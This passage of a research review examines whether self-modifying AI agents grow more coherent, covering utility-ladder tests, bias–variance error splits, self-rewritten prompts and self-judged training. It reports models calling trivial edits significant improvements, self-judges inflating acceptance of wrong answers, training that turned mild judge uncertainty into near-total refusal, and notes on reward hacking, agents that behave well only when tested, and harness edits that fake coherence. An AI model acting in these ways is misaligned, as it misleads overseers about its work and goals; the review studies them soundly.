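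They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and by a separate model, which had to agree on the order of the rungs. Each rung then went up against 30 fixed comparison statements, 20 times each, with the order of the options reversed half the time. For every ladder and comparison statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, or 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one rung to the next:

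p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of curves passed. The models ranked rungs reliably in direct comparisons, choosing the higher of two rungs from the same ladder 97.3% of the time. But a model could prefer rung 5 to rung 4 and still choose rung 4 more often than rung 5 when each was paired with the same unrelated statement.

The pass rate did not rise steadily with model size. Of GPT-5.4's three sizes, the middle one, Mini, had the highest pass rate. In this family, reasoning before answering affected the pass rate more than size did.

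| Model | Curves passing, reasoning off | Curves passing, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Unlike GPT-5.4, two of the other models benefited only slightly from reasoning, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with it on. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and much older model, passed on 60.0% of curves, slightly more than the full-sized GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, which means training smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, may help explain why Mini beats the full-sized model. They acknowledge that distillation makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

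The test is strict because a curve fails if any of its six steps dips. If each step independently had a 92% chance of not dipping, only about 60% of curves would pass. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also measured how closely each curve fits the nearest curve that never falls. The fit was good (average R² of 0.932), so the models mostly respond in the right direction, with local reversals.

A flat curve also passes. Opus 4.6 has the highest pass rate, but its average win rates barely change from the lowest rung to the highest, and with reasoning on, it has the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically clear trend (58.0%). A flat curve can be coherent if the model ranks the whole ladder above or below the comparison statement, but it can also mean that the model is insensitive to the improvement. The pass rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so it is a questionable basis for ranking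 models.

I think the low cycle rates in *Utility Engineering* and the frequent dips in the ladders can both be right, because they come from different kinds of comparison. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 will usually differ a lot in value, so even a rather noisy chooser will put them in order. Two neighbouring rungs of a ladder are close in value, so small influences, such as the wording of the comparison, can reverse their order. A utility function may therefore predict a model's choices well overall but poorly where the options are nearly equal. This matters for self-modification because an agent choosing between two versions of its own code will often face such choices.

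Other studies are similarly divided. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), eight models faced six kinds of trade-off between competing objectives, and the intensity of the scenario had a statistically significant effect on the choice in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked six models for numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay, and concluded that no single utility function could summarize the judgments. These judgments were about somebody else's preferences, so they are less direct evidence of the models' own.

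*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues the opposite, that coherence improves with scale and explicit training. Developers now train some models to behave the same way across prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail. If such training becomes standard, later models may well do better on ladders, and the improvement would again result from their developers' choices.

### Preferences that do not work as incentives

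An agent might have consistent preferences and never act on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the utility-fitting procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome. Three were lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth was political policies. The fitted utilities predicted unseen choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and all 28 fits had an accuracy of at least 0.889. By this standard, the models' preferences were highly consistent.

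They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translate from Chinese into English. They presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

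If the preferences worked as incentives, entries written for a favoured outcome should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Larger gaps in utility made no difference. Models wrote no better entries for the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than for a competition with nothing at stake.

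Zhou and Ackerman tested whether this null result arose because the models were already doing their best or because the judges couldn't tell good work from bad. When the prompt simply urged the models to do well, their entries won 76.8% of the time, and the effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Promising a harmful outcome made the work worse. So the models had room to improve, the judges could tell when they did, and at least some promised consequences affected the writing.

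Zhou and Ackerman allow that developers may have trained models to write equally well for any acceptable cause, and that strong preferences would show up elsewhere. They also did not test the most capable models. They cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals, but did not reliably predict their performance on tasks. The safest reading is that a model's ranking of outcomes can guide what it recommends without affecting how hard it works.

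This is a problem for premise 2, which assumes that an agent treats a loss as a reason to change itself. A money pump harms an agent only if the agent cares about what it loses. A model that doesn't write a better essay to get an outcome it ranks near the top may not rewrite its code to get that outcome either. Consistent answers to forced choices are therefore weak evidence that self-modification will make an agent pursue anything.

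### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Measuring the consistency of errors requires a different experiment. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory, which holds that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. His evidence was a survey in which separate groups of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence and by coherence. The entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent.

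*The Hot Mess of AI* measures error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, instead of relying on these opinions. The researchers asked each model every question at least 30 times. If the right answer is B, a model that nearly always answers C has high bias on that question, and one that scatters its answers among A, C and D has high variance. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge (GPQA and MMLU), real software bugs (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026.

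The clearest finding is that, on every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer, the researchers split the attempts at each question by whether they were longer or shorter than the median for that question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although their accuracy was about the same.

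Longer reasoning may not itself cause error-incoherence. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, which lets a model reason for longer on every question, error-incoherence fell slightly for all the models except Sonnet 4. When a model reasons at length on a question it usually answers quickly, the extra length may be a symptom of existing uncertainty.

The findings on scale are mixed. With the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence on easy questions fell as size increased. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on both. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they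 learned to reach it reliably.

*The Hot Mess of AI* gives two reasons to expect this. A language model does not start out as an optimizer and has to be trained to act like one, and small random deviations add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Critics respond to the first point that models have to be trained for every useful ability, including writing grammatical English, and that AI companies put enormous effort into training them to finish long tasks.

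### Whether the ratio measures danger

Critics also object that the ratio says little about how dangerous a model is. Two invented agents illustrate the objection, and a third makes it sharper:

| Agent | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 50% |
| Second | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Third | 0.002 | 0.198 | 0.20 | 99% |

The second agent is nearly twice as incoherent as the first by this measure, but its error is one eighteenth as large. The third has the same ratio as the second but twenty times the error. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an error-incoherence of zero. The ratio alone is therefore not enough to tell which of these systems is safe to use.

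The objection is correct, but the measure is still useful. The researchers designed the ratio to describe the type of error separately from the amount, as the revised summary of *The Hot Mess of AI* now states. They also renamed the quantity "error-incoherence" after readers took "incoherence" to mean more than they had measured. Their argument is about the errors that remain as total error falls. A system pursuing a wrong goal over months and across many copies of itself has to deviate in the same way repeatedly, which would appear as bias. The systematic part of the error is 900 times smaller in the second agent than in the first, so any harm the second agent does will more likely resemble an accident than a plan.

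That reassurance depends on what the tests cover. A model that behaved well when tested but pursued another goal otherwise would still show low bias. The researchers acknowledge that they can measure bias only where a well-defined correct answer exists, which limits what they can conclude about hidden or open-ended goals.

There is also a difficulty with tasks that are simply passed or failed, which most self-modification loops use. Suppose an agent passes a certain test with probability p, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The target is 1, so

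bias² = (1 − p)²
variance = p(1 − p)
error = 1 − p

For a single test, error-incoherence (variance divided by error) equals the pass rate, p. An agent that improves from passing 20% of the time to 90% therefore goes from 20% incoherent to 90% incoherent. This doesn't explain the finding about long software tasks, since lower pass rates on harder tests would reduce the ratio. But if a loop gradually raises an agent's pass rate, its error-incoherence will tend to rise too, whatever happens to its goals, so an experimenter would have to report bias and variance separately.

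An agent can also lower the ratio without changing its goals. The researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If the first agent in the table edited its harness to average nine independent answers, its variance would fall from 0.09 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 50% to 10%. It would look far more coherent but still make the same systematic mistakes. Averaging is less useful for agents that act in the world, because they often cannot undo one attempt before making the next.

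The most important qualification for self-modifying agents is that the training objective may differ from the intended one. *The Hot Mess of AI* divides bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what its designers intended. Suppose these are 0.1 and 0.2, in the same direction, so that bias² is 0.3² = 0.09. If a more capable system removes the first part and all its variance, the remaining error is 0.2² = 0.04, all of it systematic. The researchers expect the second part to dominate when the objective is badly specified, so they think reward hacking deserves relatively more attention. A loop that selects changes by a proxy score could leave only this systematic error, and an experimenter who measured bias against the proxy score would not detect it.

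### Following an agent from version to version

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that fits a utility function to each version of a self-modifying agent or splits each version's errors into bias and variance. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the related question of whether behavioural requirements survive repeated revisions as "a longitudinal research problem" that remains open.

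The nearest thing is a small experiment on a model that trains itself. In a self-rewarding language model, the model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them, and then trains on its own scores through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the better answer in each pair more likely. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three iterations of this with Mistral-7B, a small model. After each one they compared two measures of what the model preferred. The first was the verdict it gave when asked to judge. The second was the preference implicit in its weights, which depends on how much more likely training had made each answer:

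r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x

Here π is the current model, π₀ is the reference model and β is a constant. The last term cancels in comparisons between two answers to the same prompt x. If the model had one coherent set of preferences, the two measures should usually have agreed.

| Iteration | Disagreement on pairs already used for training | Disagreement on new pairs |
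|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.00% | 49.53% |
| 2 | 48.61% | 50.33% |
| 3 | 48.29% | 52.47% |

Two judges choosing at random would disagree on half of the pairs. Disagreement fell slightly on the pairs the model had trained on and rose slightly on new ones, so the experiment gives no evidence that the model was becoming more coherent in general. Three iterations of one small model cannot settle the question, and agreement between two measures is a narrower property than fitting a utility function. But the result is evidence against the idea that repeated self-training produces consistency by itself.

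Zhou and colleagues did improve consistency when they added a penalty for disagreement between the two measures and trained only on pairs where the measures agreed. This also improved the model's answers. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) used a similar idea across iterations. They compared the current model's rankings with its predecessor's and gave less weight to preferences on which the two disagreed. They argue that forcing a model to choose between answers of nearly equal quality creates noisy preferences, which later training amplifies. In both experiments, the researchers chose to train for consistency, and neither model found an inconsistency and decided to remove it.

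Other studies follow successive versions of models but measure something other than coherence. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values expressed by GPT, Qwen and Llama models became more concentrated over successive releases, but developers trained those versions, rather than the models themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models rewrote their own prompts in 54 runs and their stated values stayed stable, but nobody fitted utilities to their choices.

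One source of evidence about errors is how much results vary when the whole loop is run again. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) did three runs each of two systems that store lessons in memory, using web-browsing tasks. Scores varied more between runs with the memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 percentage points. Chance events early in a run affect what the agent writes down, and its notes affect later tasks. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that variance between runs grows over successive rounds. In AIDE², by contrast, variation between runs fell.

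This is variation between lineages, so it doesn't show whether any single version has become more erratic. Two lineages could end in agents that are each perfectly consistent but make different mistakes.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) comes somewhat closer. Its agent repairs its own mistakes and stores the lessons, and the researchers ran the complete process eight times on 89 computer tasks. Average success rose from 51.8% to 64.0%, and successes clearly became more consistent, with the number of tasks solved in all eight runs rising from 23 to 43. Failures may not have become more consistent. The number of tasks never solved fell from 23 to 17, but these tasks still accounted for about 53% of all failures, compared with 54% before the process. This measure is crude because an agent can fail the same task in different ways, and it compares only a beginning and an end.

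A proper measurement would have to question the whole agent, including its current prompt, memory and control code. If only those parts change and the weights stay fixed, the bare model will give the same answers to forced choices at every iteration, apart from random variation.

A study of self-modifying agents would also need many runs of each version. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) describes two successive iterations in which an agent's workflow files were byte-for-byte identical. On the same task, the first run won all six of its comparisons with a fixed baseline, while the second got stuck repeating a command and lost all six. Comparing only these two runs would suggest that the agent had changed completely. At 30 runs per task, the minimum in *The Hot Mess of AI*, following ten versions over 100 tasks would take 30,000 runs.

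## Experiments in which the model judges its own changes

The old argument is about an agent that finds its own faults and decides which repairs to keep. The nearest experimental equivalent is a loop in which one model both proposes and judges the changes, with no outside score to override its judgments. If premise 2 holds for language models, the agent in this loop should notice its faults, correct them, and eventually run out of things to correct.

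### Six models and an empty prompt

The fullest study of this kind is Oleg Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves*. Stroganov gave six models, released in 2024 and 2025, tools to write their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each prompt started empty. In each iteration, the model read the current version, drafted a new one, and held test conversations with a copy of itself running on the draft. It then committed the draft, discarded it, or declared that no further change would help, which ended the run. After a commit, it left a handover message for the next iteration.

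Each run used one of three instructions. The "freedom" instruction assigned the model no goal. The "happiness" instruction asked it to create a happier version of itself. The "improvement" instruction asked it to create a better version and let it decide what "better" meant. All three told the model that it was free to stop. The experiment had three runs for each combination of model and instruction, 54 in total, and 3,727 test conversations. When the model did not end a run itself, the run usually stopped at a limit of 20 iterations.

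| Model | Runs the model ended itself | Drafts rejected | Test conversations per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 68.2% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 67% | 18.1% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 15.8% | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 22% | 43.8% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 3.6% | 2.8 |

Whether a run stopped depended more on the model than on the instruction, though the instruction also had an effect. Models stopped in 15 of the 18 freedom runs, 9 of the happiness runs and 7 of the improvement runs. Grok-4 always stopped under the freedom and happiness instructions and never under the improvement instruction. The Claude models always stopped, usually within three versions.

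Early stopping may just be a habit from training, or an effect of default instructions that the companies add and Stroganov could not see, rather than a sign that an agent has settled its preferences. The Claude models' behavior fits settled preferences, since they tested their drafts most and rejected most of them. But Gemini also rejected many drafts and rarely stopped, and Grok reused old test questions far more than any other model without ever stopping under the improvement instruction. A model that stops after one or two versions also leaves very few versions in which to look for growing coherence.

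The longest lineage came from a GPT-4o improvement run that Stroganov let continue past the limit to see whether it would stop by itself. It reached 101 versions without stopping. The prompt's length settled at 200 to 300 words, but typically about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. Version 50 has the same eight sections as version 49, with "Enhanced" changed to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic". GPT-4o called this a "significant improvement" in its commit note. Grok made smaller edits but described them just as confidently. One commit only added "health literacy" to a list, and Grok called the result "a genuine step forward".

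### Whether later versions were better

To check such claims, Stroganov compared successive versions. For a sample of commits, he took a test question that the model had used and generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new. The same model, running on the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which was which. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped. Stroganov counted a preference only if it chose the same answer both times, and otherwise counted the pair as indistinguishable. The comparison leaves out Gemini because its model was no longer available.

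| Model | Comparisons | New version better | Old version better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o could not reliably tell the new version from the previous one for any of its 20 sampled changes. GPT-5.1's new versions lost to the older ones 8 to 3, mostly because its prompts grew long and the older prompts produced shorter, more concrete answers.

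The Claude models have better results, but most of their wins come from the first commit, which replaces an empty prompt. Opus won five of its six comparisons at that step. Its later changes were compared only four times, with two wins, one loss and one tie, and Sonnet's only twice, with no wins. Across all five models, the first self-written prompt beat having no prompt in just 9 of 16 comparisons.

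A judge choosing at random would pick the same answer in both orders about half the time, so GPT-4o's 20 reversals in a row would happen by chance about once in a million. GPT-4o must have been choosing by position, favouring either the first answer or the second. A judge with a strong position bias will do this when two answers are nearly equal, and perhaps also when they are not. Stroganov acknowledges that the comparison shows whether a model can detect a difference between its own outputs, not whether one exists. An outside judge might have found some of GPT-4o's changes better or worse, but the loop used only GPT-4o's own judgments.

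A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, but no model allowed for this noise in its tests. Stroganov searched all 631 notes in which models explained a commit, an evaluation or a decision to stop under the improvement instruction, and found none in which a model considered that an apparent difference might be due to chance. No model repeated a test to check. If a draft is exactly as good as the current version, a single comparison will favour the draft about half the time. After 20 such drafts, a loop that relies on single comparisons will have added about ten changes to the prompt that don't affect quality but may affect anything else. The theory of selection by benchmark predicts this kind of drift only for preferences that no test touches, but here it can also affect the qualities that the model is trying to test.

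This is a practical obstacle for premise 2. To repair itself, an agent has to recognize which version is better, and at least two of these models mostly could not.

### Values that the prompts state

The models' stated values varied less than their wording. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model, usually from the first version. A search of all 134 prompts from the freedom runs for words about deception, domination and seeking power found none. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without any loop. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers slightly more than the other models' answers. The prompts seem mainly to reflect values the models had already acquired in training.

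But 22 of the 54 runs at some point dropped at least one of the four core value families, which are groups of related words for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. The Claude models tended to lose them by shortening their prompts. In one happiness run, Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." GPT-4o and Gemini added and removed value words at a fairly constant rate without settling on a set.

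The study measures what the prompts state, so the values they kept or lost are weak evidence of how the models would behave. Sonnet may still have been helpful after its prompt stopped mentioning help, because its weights had not changed. GPT-4o's prompt kept mentioning honesty through 101 versions, but nobody tested whether those versions would be honest when lying would have served them better.

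The instruction could also quickly change what the prompt said. Under "improvement", 99% of versions mentioned the user, compared with 31% under "happiness". By the tenth version of a happiness run, GPT-4o's prompt no longer mentioned being an AI. The instruction in these runs was to make the model happier, and explicitly not the user, so this change isn't goal drift. But it shows that little of an agent's stated purpose may survive if the loop's instruction doesn't call for it.

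### Gemini's returning personas

In one happiness run, Gemini-3 Pro gave its versions named personas, each of which criticized the one before. The Gardener replaced the Weaver, whose joy was in tying ideas together, because a tapestry "does not grow". Resonance replaced the Gardener because managing a garden is a burden. The Prism replaced Resonance because always changing shape to suit the user was tiring, though all four personas later reappeared.

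| Persona | Versions in which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Prism | 4, 8, 17 |
| Gardener | 5, 11, 15, 20 |
| Resonance | 7, 12, 16 |
| Weaver | 10, 14, 19 |

At face value, this list contains a preference cycle. Gemini replaced the Prism with the Gardener at version 5, the Gardener with Resonance at version 16, and Resonance with the Prism at version 17. It could have kept the existing persona each time. Its choices were consistent in one respect, since the Gardener followed the Weaver on all three occasions.

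Strictly, however, a cycle requires one chooser facing the same options, and here both the chooser and the options changed. Gemini wrote each persona afresh, so the Gardener of version 20 was a variation on the Gardener of version 5. Before each choice, the model had just read the current persona, and it went on to write in that persona's voice. A Weaver that prefers the Gardener and a Gardener that prefers Resonance can each have a consistent ranking, but the rankings differ because different prompts produced them.

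The instruction's wording probably explains much of the looping. Asking for a happier version implies that the current one is lacking, and Gemini gave a reason why every time. Under "improvement" it also invented personas, but these progressed from "Strategic Thought Partner" to "Insight Engine" without looping. Under "freedom" it invented none. An agent that always prefers something new to what it has, but has few metaphors to draw on, will return to old ones even without circular preferences about them.

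Poor memory may have contributed to this. The tools returned only the current prompt and the latest handover message, so at version 15 Gemini may not have known that it had already tried and rejected the Gardener twice. This limit would also have made it hard to follow Thornley's rule for avoiding losses, which forbids an agent to choose anything worse than an option it has turned down.

The loop is therefore better explained as a by-product of the prompt than as a preference cycle. The lineage still used up iterations and test conversations returning to where it had been. To distinguish between the explanations, an experimenter could fix the text of the four personas and offer them in pairs, first to the model without a persona and then to the model running on each persona. Cycles in the choices of the model without a persona would be evidence of circular preferences. If the choices changed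 only when the persona did, the loop would be due to a different persona making the choice each time.

### An agent shaped by its evaluator's taste

An agent can also take on its judge's preferences. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, studied this with a self-adapting agent that changes only a list of eleven weights. Each weight gives the chance that the agent will start a task with a certain instruction, such as to work step by step or to think outside the box. In each round, the agent draws an instruction and answers a task twice, once with that instruction and once with a fixed reference instruction. An evaluator model picks the better answer. A win raises the drawn instruction's weight by about 8%, and a loss lowers it by about 4%.

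Liu measured how far preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. Let w_V be the weights after training on visual tasks alone, and w_TV the weights after training on text tasks first and visual tasks second. The coupling coefficient is

γ = ‖w_TV − w_V‖ / ‖w_V‖

If the earlier training has no lasting effect, γ is 0. With only two instructions, γ would be about 1.03 for an agent that ended at 20% and 80% when it would otherwise have ended at 80% and 20%.

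Across eight conditions and 112 runs, average γ for this order of training ranged from 0.00 to 1.18. The highest value came from eight runs in May 2026 with GPT-4o as the evaluator. In those runs, the tasks the agent met first strongly affected what it came to favour. In June, eight runs of the same procedure with the same named version of GPT-4o all gave a γ of exactly 0. Liu concludes that OpenAI had updated the model without announcing it, and that such measurements can become invalid within weeks.

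The exact zeros suggest a more mundane explanation, that the agent's weights never changed, perhaps because the evaluator's verdicts were not getting through. The agent draws its instructions at random, so two training histories should leave slightly different weights even if the evaluator has no preferences. When Liu repeated the test on 27 June through another access service, strong coupling returned, with a γ of 1.25 from text to visual tasks. The paper describes an official replication as completed in one passage and as not attempted in another. An experimenter who had run only the May batch or only the June batch would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

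When the agent's own model, DeepSeek-chat, did the judging, γ was zero in 97% of 30 runs. This may not indicate stability, because in a separate test the model came to favour instructions without regard to their accuracy. Liu warns that the judge may have been unable to tell the answers apart. Answers written under the same instruction shared hardly more vocabulary than answers written under different ones, so there may have been few differences to detect. The evaluators were probably reacting to format, such as numbered steps. The audit is therefore weak evidence about any particular evaluator, but it shows how an agent could acquire what look like preferences from what its judge favours and the order of its tasks.

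### Training on one's own verdicts

The models' weights stayed fixed in both studies. Self-rewarding training also changes the weights, so a preference in the judge can become a disposition in the next version.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) makes a theoretical case for such training. In one form it studies, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already assigns to it, so training shifts probability toward answers that were already likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each round squares the probabilities of two possible answers and rescales them to add up to 1. An answer that starts at 60% rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. The model makes fewer mistakes if that answer is right, but makes the same mistake nearly every time if it is wrong. In the second case its error consistency rises, even though training has given it no new information about the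 question or itself.

The method can work well when a model's most common answer tends to be right. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or admit ignorance. One version of the training used no answer key or judge. It rewarded the model for giving the answer that most of its own earlier samples agreed on, and for abstaining where they disagreed. On new questions, this version came within 0.2 points, on a 100-point scale, of training with the answer key. The model had learned to do in one attempt what it could already do by voting over 32 samples.

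Judges did more harm. One judge, set to accept only the 35% of answers in which it had the most confidence, rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of these capitals that it had previously been able to name. When Yue and Vance blocked the phrase "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused. It had even refused to give most of the answers that its judge would have accepted. Training had turned the judge's mild uncertainty into near-total refusal, which made the model's behaviour more uniform than the judge's but also worse. Greater consistency is therefore not reliable evidence that a model's faults have been fixed. Each experiment ran only one round of training, so the results do not show what would happen if the trained model became the next judge.

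In Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a key, and trained on those judgments. Zhou measured accuracy with a hidden answer key. After two iterations, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%. In runs of five iterations, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key, accuracy rose slightly and acceptance did not inflate, so the problem was the reward, not the training method.

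A short calculation shows how large the gap can get. If a is the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, then

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

If a model is right 20% of the time and its judge accepts every right answer and 90% of wrong ones, the acceptance rate is 92%, a gap of 72 points above the model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time can be overrated by at most 10 points. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the models' reasoning. When the models reasoned normally, the gap was only 9 to 13 points, and on a test of common misconceptions there was no gap. Self-judgment is therefore most misleading on tasks the model usually fails, which are also the tasks its developers most want it to improve on.

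In their survey, Ren and colleagues recommend reporting results with a different judge from the one that steered the loop. Zhou's results suggest that this may not be enough. A panel of judges from three model families, all of which had to agree, still accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's worked far better, cutting the acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. It also prevented the inflation when Zhou used it as the training reward.

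### Self-preference and repetition

A popular explanation for such failures is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. A strong self-preference would push a model further toward its own habits with every round of self-judgment. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which reviews measurements made since 2024, describes the effect as real but small, uneven, and mostly due to style. In one experiment it cites, 20 judges compared pairs of equally good answers. Eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

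Some of the measured bias is just uncertainty on the judge's part. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared judges with others of similar ability. This reduced the measured self-preference on a set of mathematics problems by about 99%, but 7 of 11 models still showed it on a general-knowledge test. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested whether judges ranked their own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did, and found that all of them did. Self-preference exists, but whether a given model shows it on a given task has to be measured.

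In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or cynicism about people, and then trained each generation on the output of the last. When every generation started again from the original model and imitated its predecessor's text, the trait usually held steady or faded. It grew markedly in only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents.

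The trait did grow reliably when each model started from its predecessor's weights and was trained to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. Some of these runs ended in an extreme form of the trait, with short, repetitive sentences. Roe and colleagues built this preference for recent output into the training data, so their result doesn't show that models would develop it on their own. It does suggest that accumulating changes matters more than repeating the training. Restarting from the original model mostly removed the effect, but a self-modifying agent that keeps all its changes gives up this precaution.

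A model can pick up a judge's preferences even when the answers being judged have nothing to do with those preferences. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had small models write lists of invented words or of numbers. The judge was the same base model with an added preference for one animal, for instance through a prompt telling it that it loved elephants. Training on the judge's scores shifted the model toward that animal in 17 of 48 experimental conditions. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by several percent and rarely changing which animal the model named. This way of passing on preferences still matters for agents that edit both their prompts and their weights, because a preference could remain in the weights after someone has deleted it from the judge's prompt.

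### Changing the judge without losing the standard

A better judge helps only if it can see the relevant evidence. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a pilot study in which an agent repeatedly changed a piece of work whose success depended on simulated users it could not inspect. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes brought no gain or made things worse. A strong judge model that read the whole work and its own past verdicts helped little. Of the changes it accepted, 44% were harmful, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the judge could see success or failure in the work itself, the same model stopped mistaking failure for progress. The agent was changing its work and not itself, but a self-modifying agent faces the same difficulty whenever its judge can't see the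 effects of an edit.

If the judge never changes, the agent may outgrow it or learn its weaknesses. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the judge change too in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, but they tie it to a ground-truth anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers or human verdicts. The name combines Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with biology's Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. Unlike Schmidhuber's machine, the system relies on trials rather than proofs.

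It keeps an archive of workspaces, each holding agents that do a task, evaluators that judge it, and a further agent that edits both. The search runs in epochs:

1. One evaluator stays frozen for the whole epoch and scores every task agent, so all of them face the same standard.
2. Meanwhile, the system tests new evaluators on the anchor.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator takes over only if it has beaten the old one on the anchor. A tie leaves the old one in place.
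4. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from two standards cannot be compared.

In the paper-writing experiment, for example, the task agents write scientific papers and the evaluators review them. The anchor consists of papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. If the writers could choose a reviewer based on the scores it gave them, they would choose a lenient one, much as Everitt's hedonistic agent replaces its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. Under the anchor rule, a reviewer gains no advantage by giving the current writers high scores.

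The system also accounts for noise, which Stroganov's runs did not. It ranks agents and evaluators by a cautious estimate of their success rate, a low percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), where S and F count successes and failures. At the fifth percentile, 8 successes in 10 trials give an estimate of 0.53, and 80 in 100 give about 0.73. A candidate with a short lucky streak therefore doesn't displace one with a long good record. If every estimated anchor score is within η of the true one, the evaluator with the highest estimate is at most 2η worse than the old one. For example, if scores are accurate to within 2 percentage points, a replacement can be at most 4 points worse.

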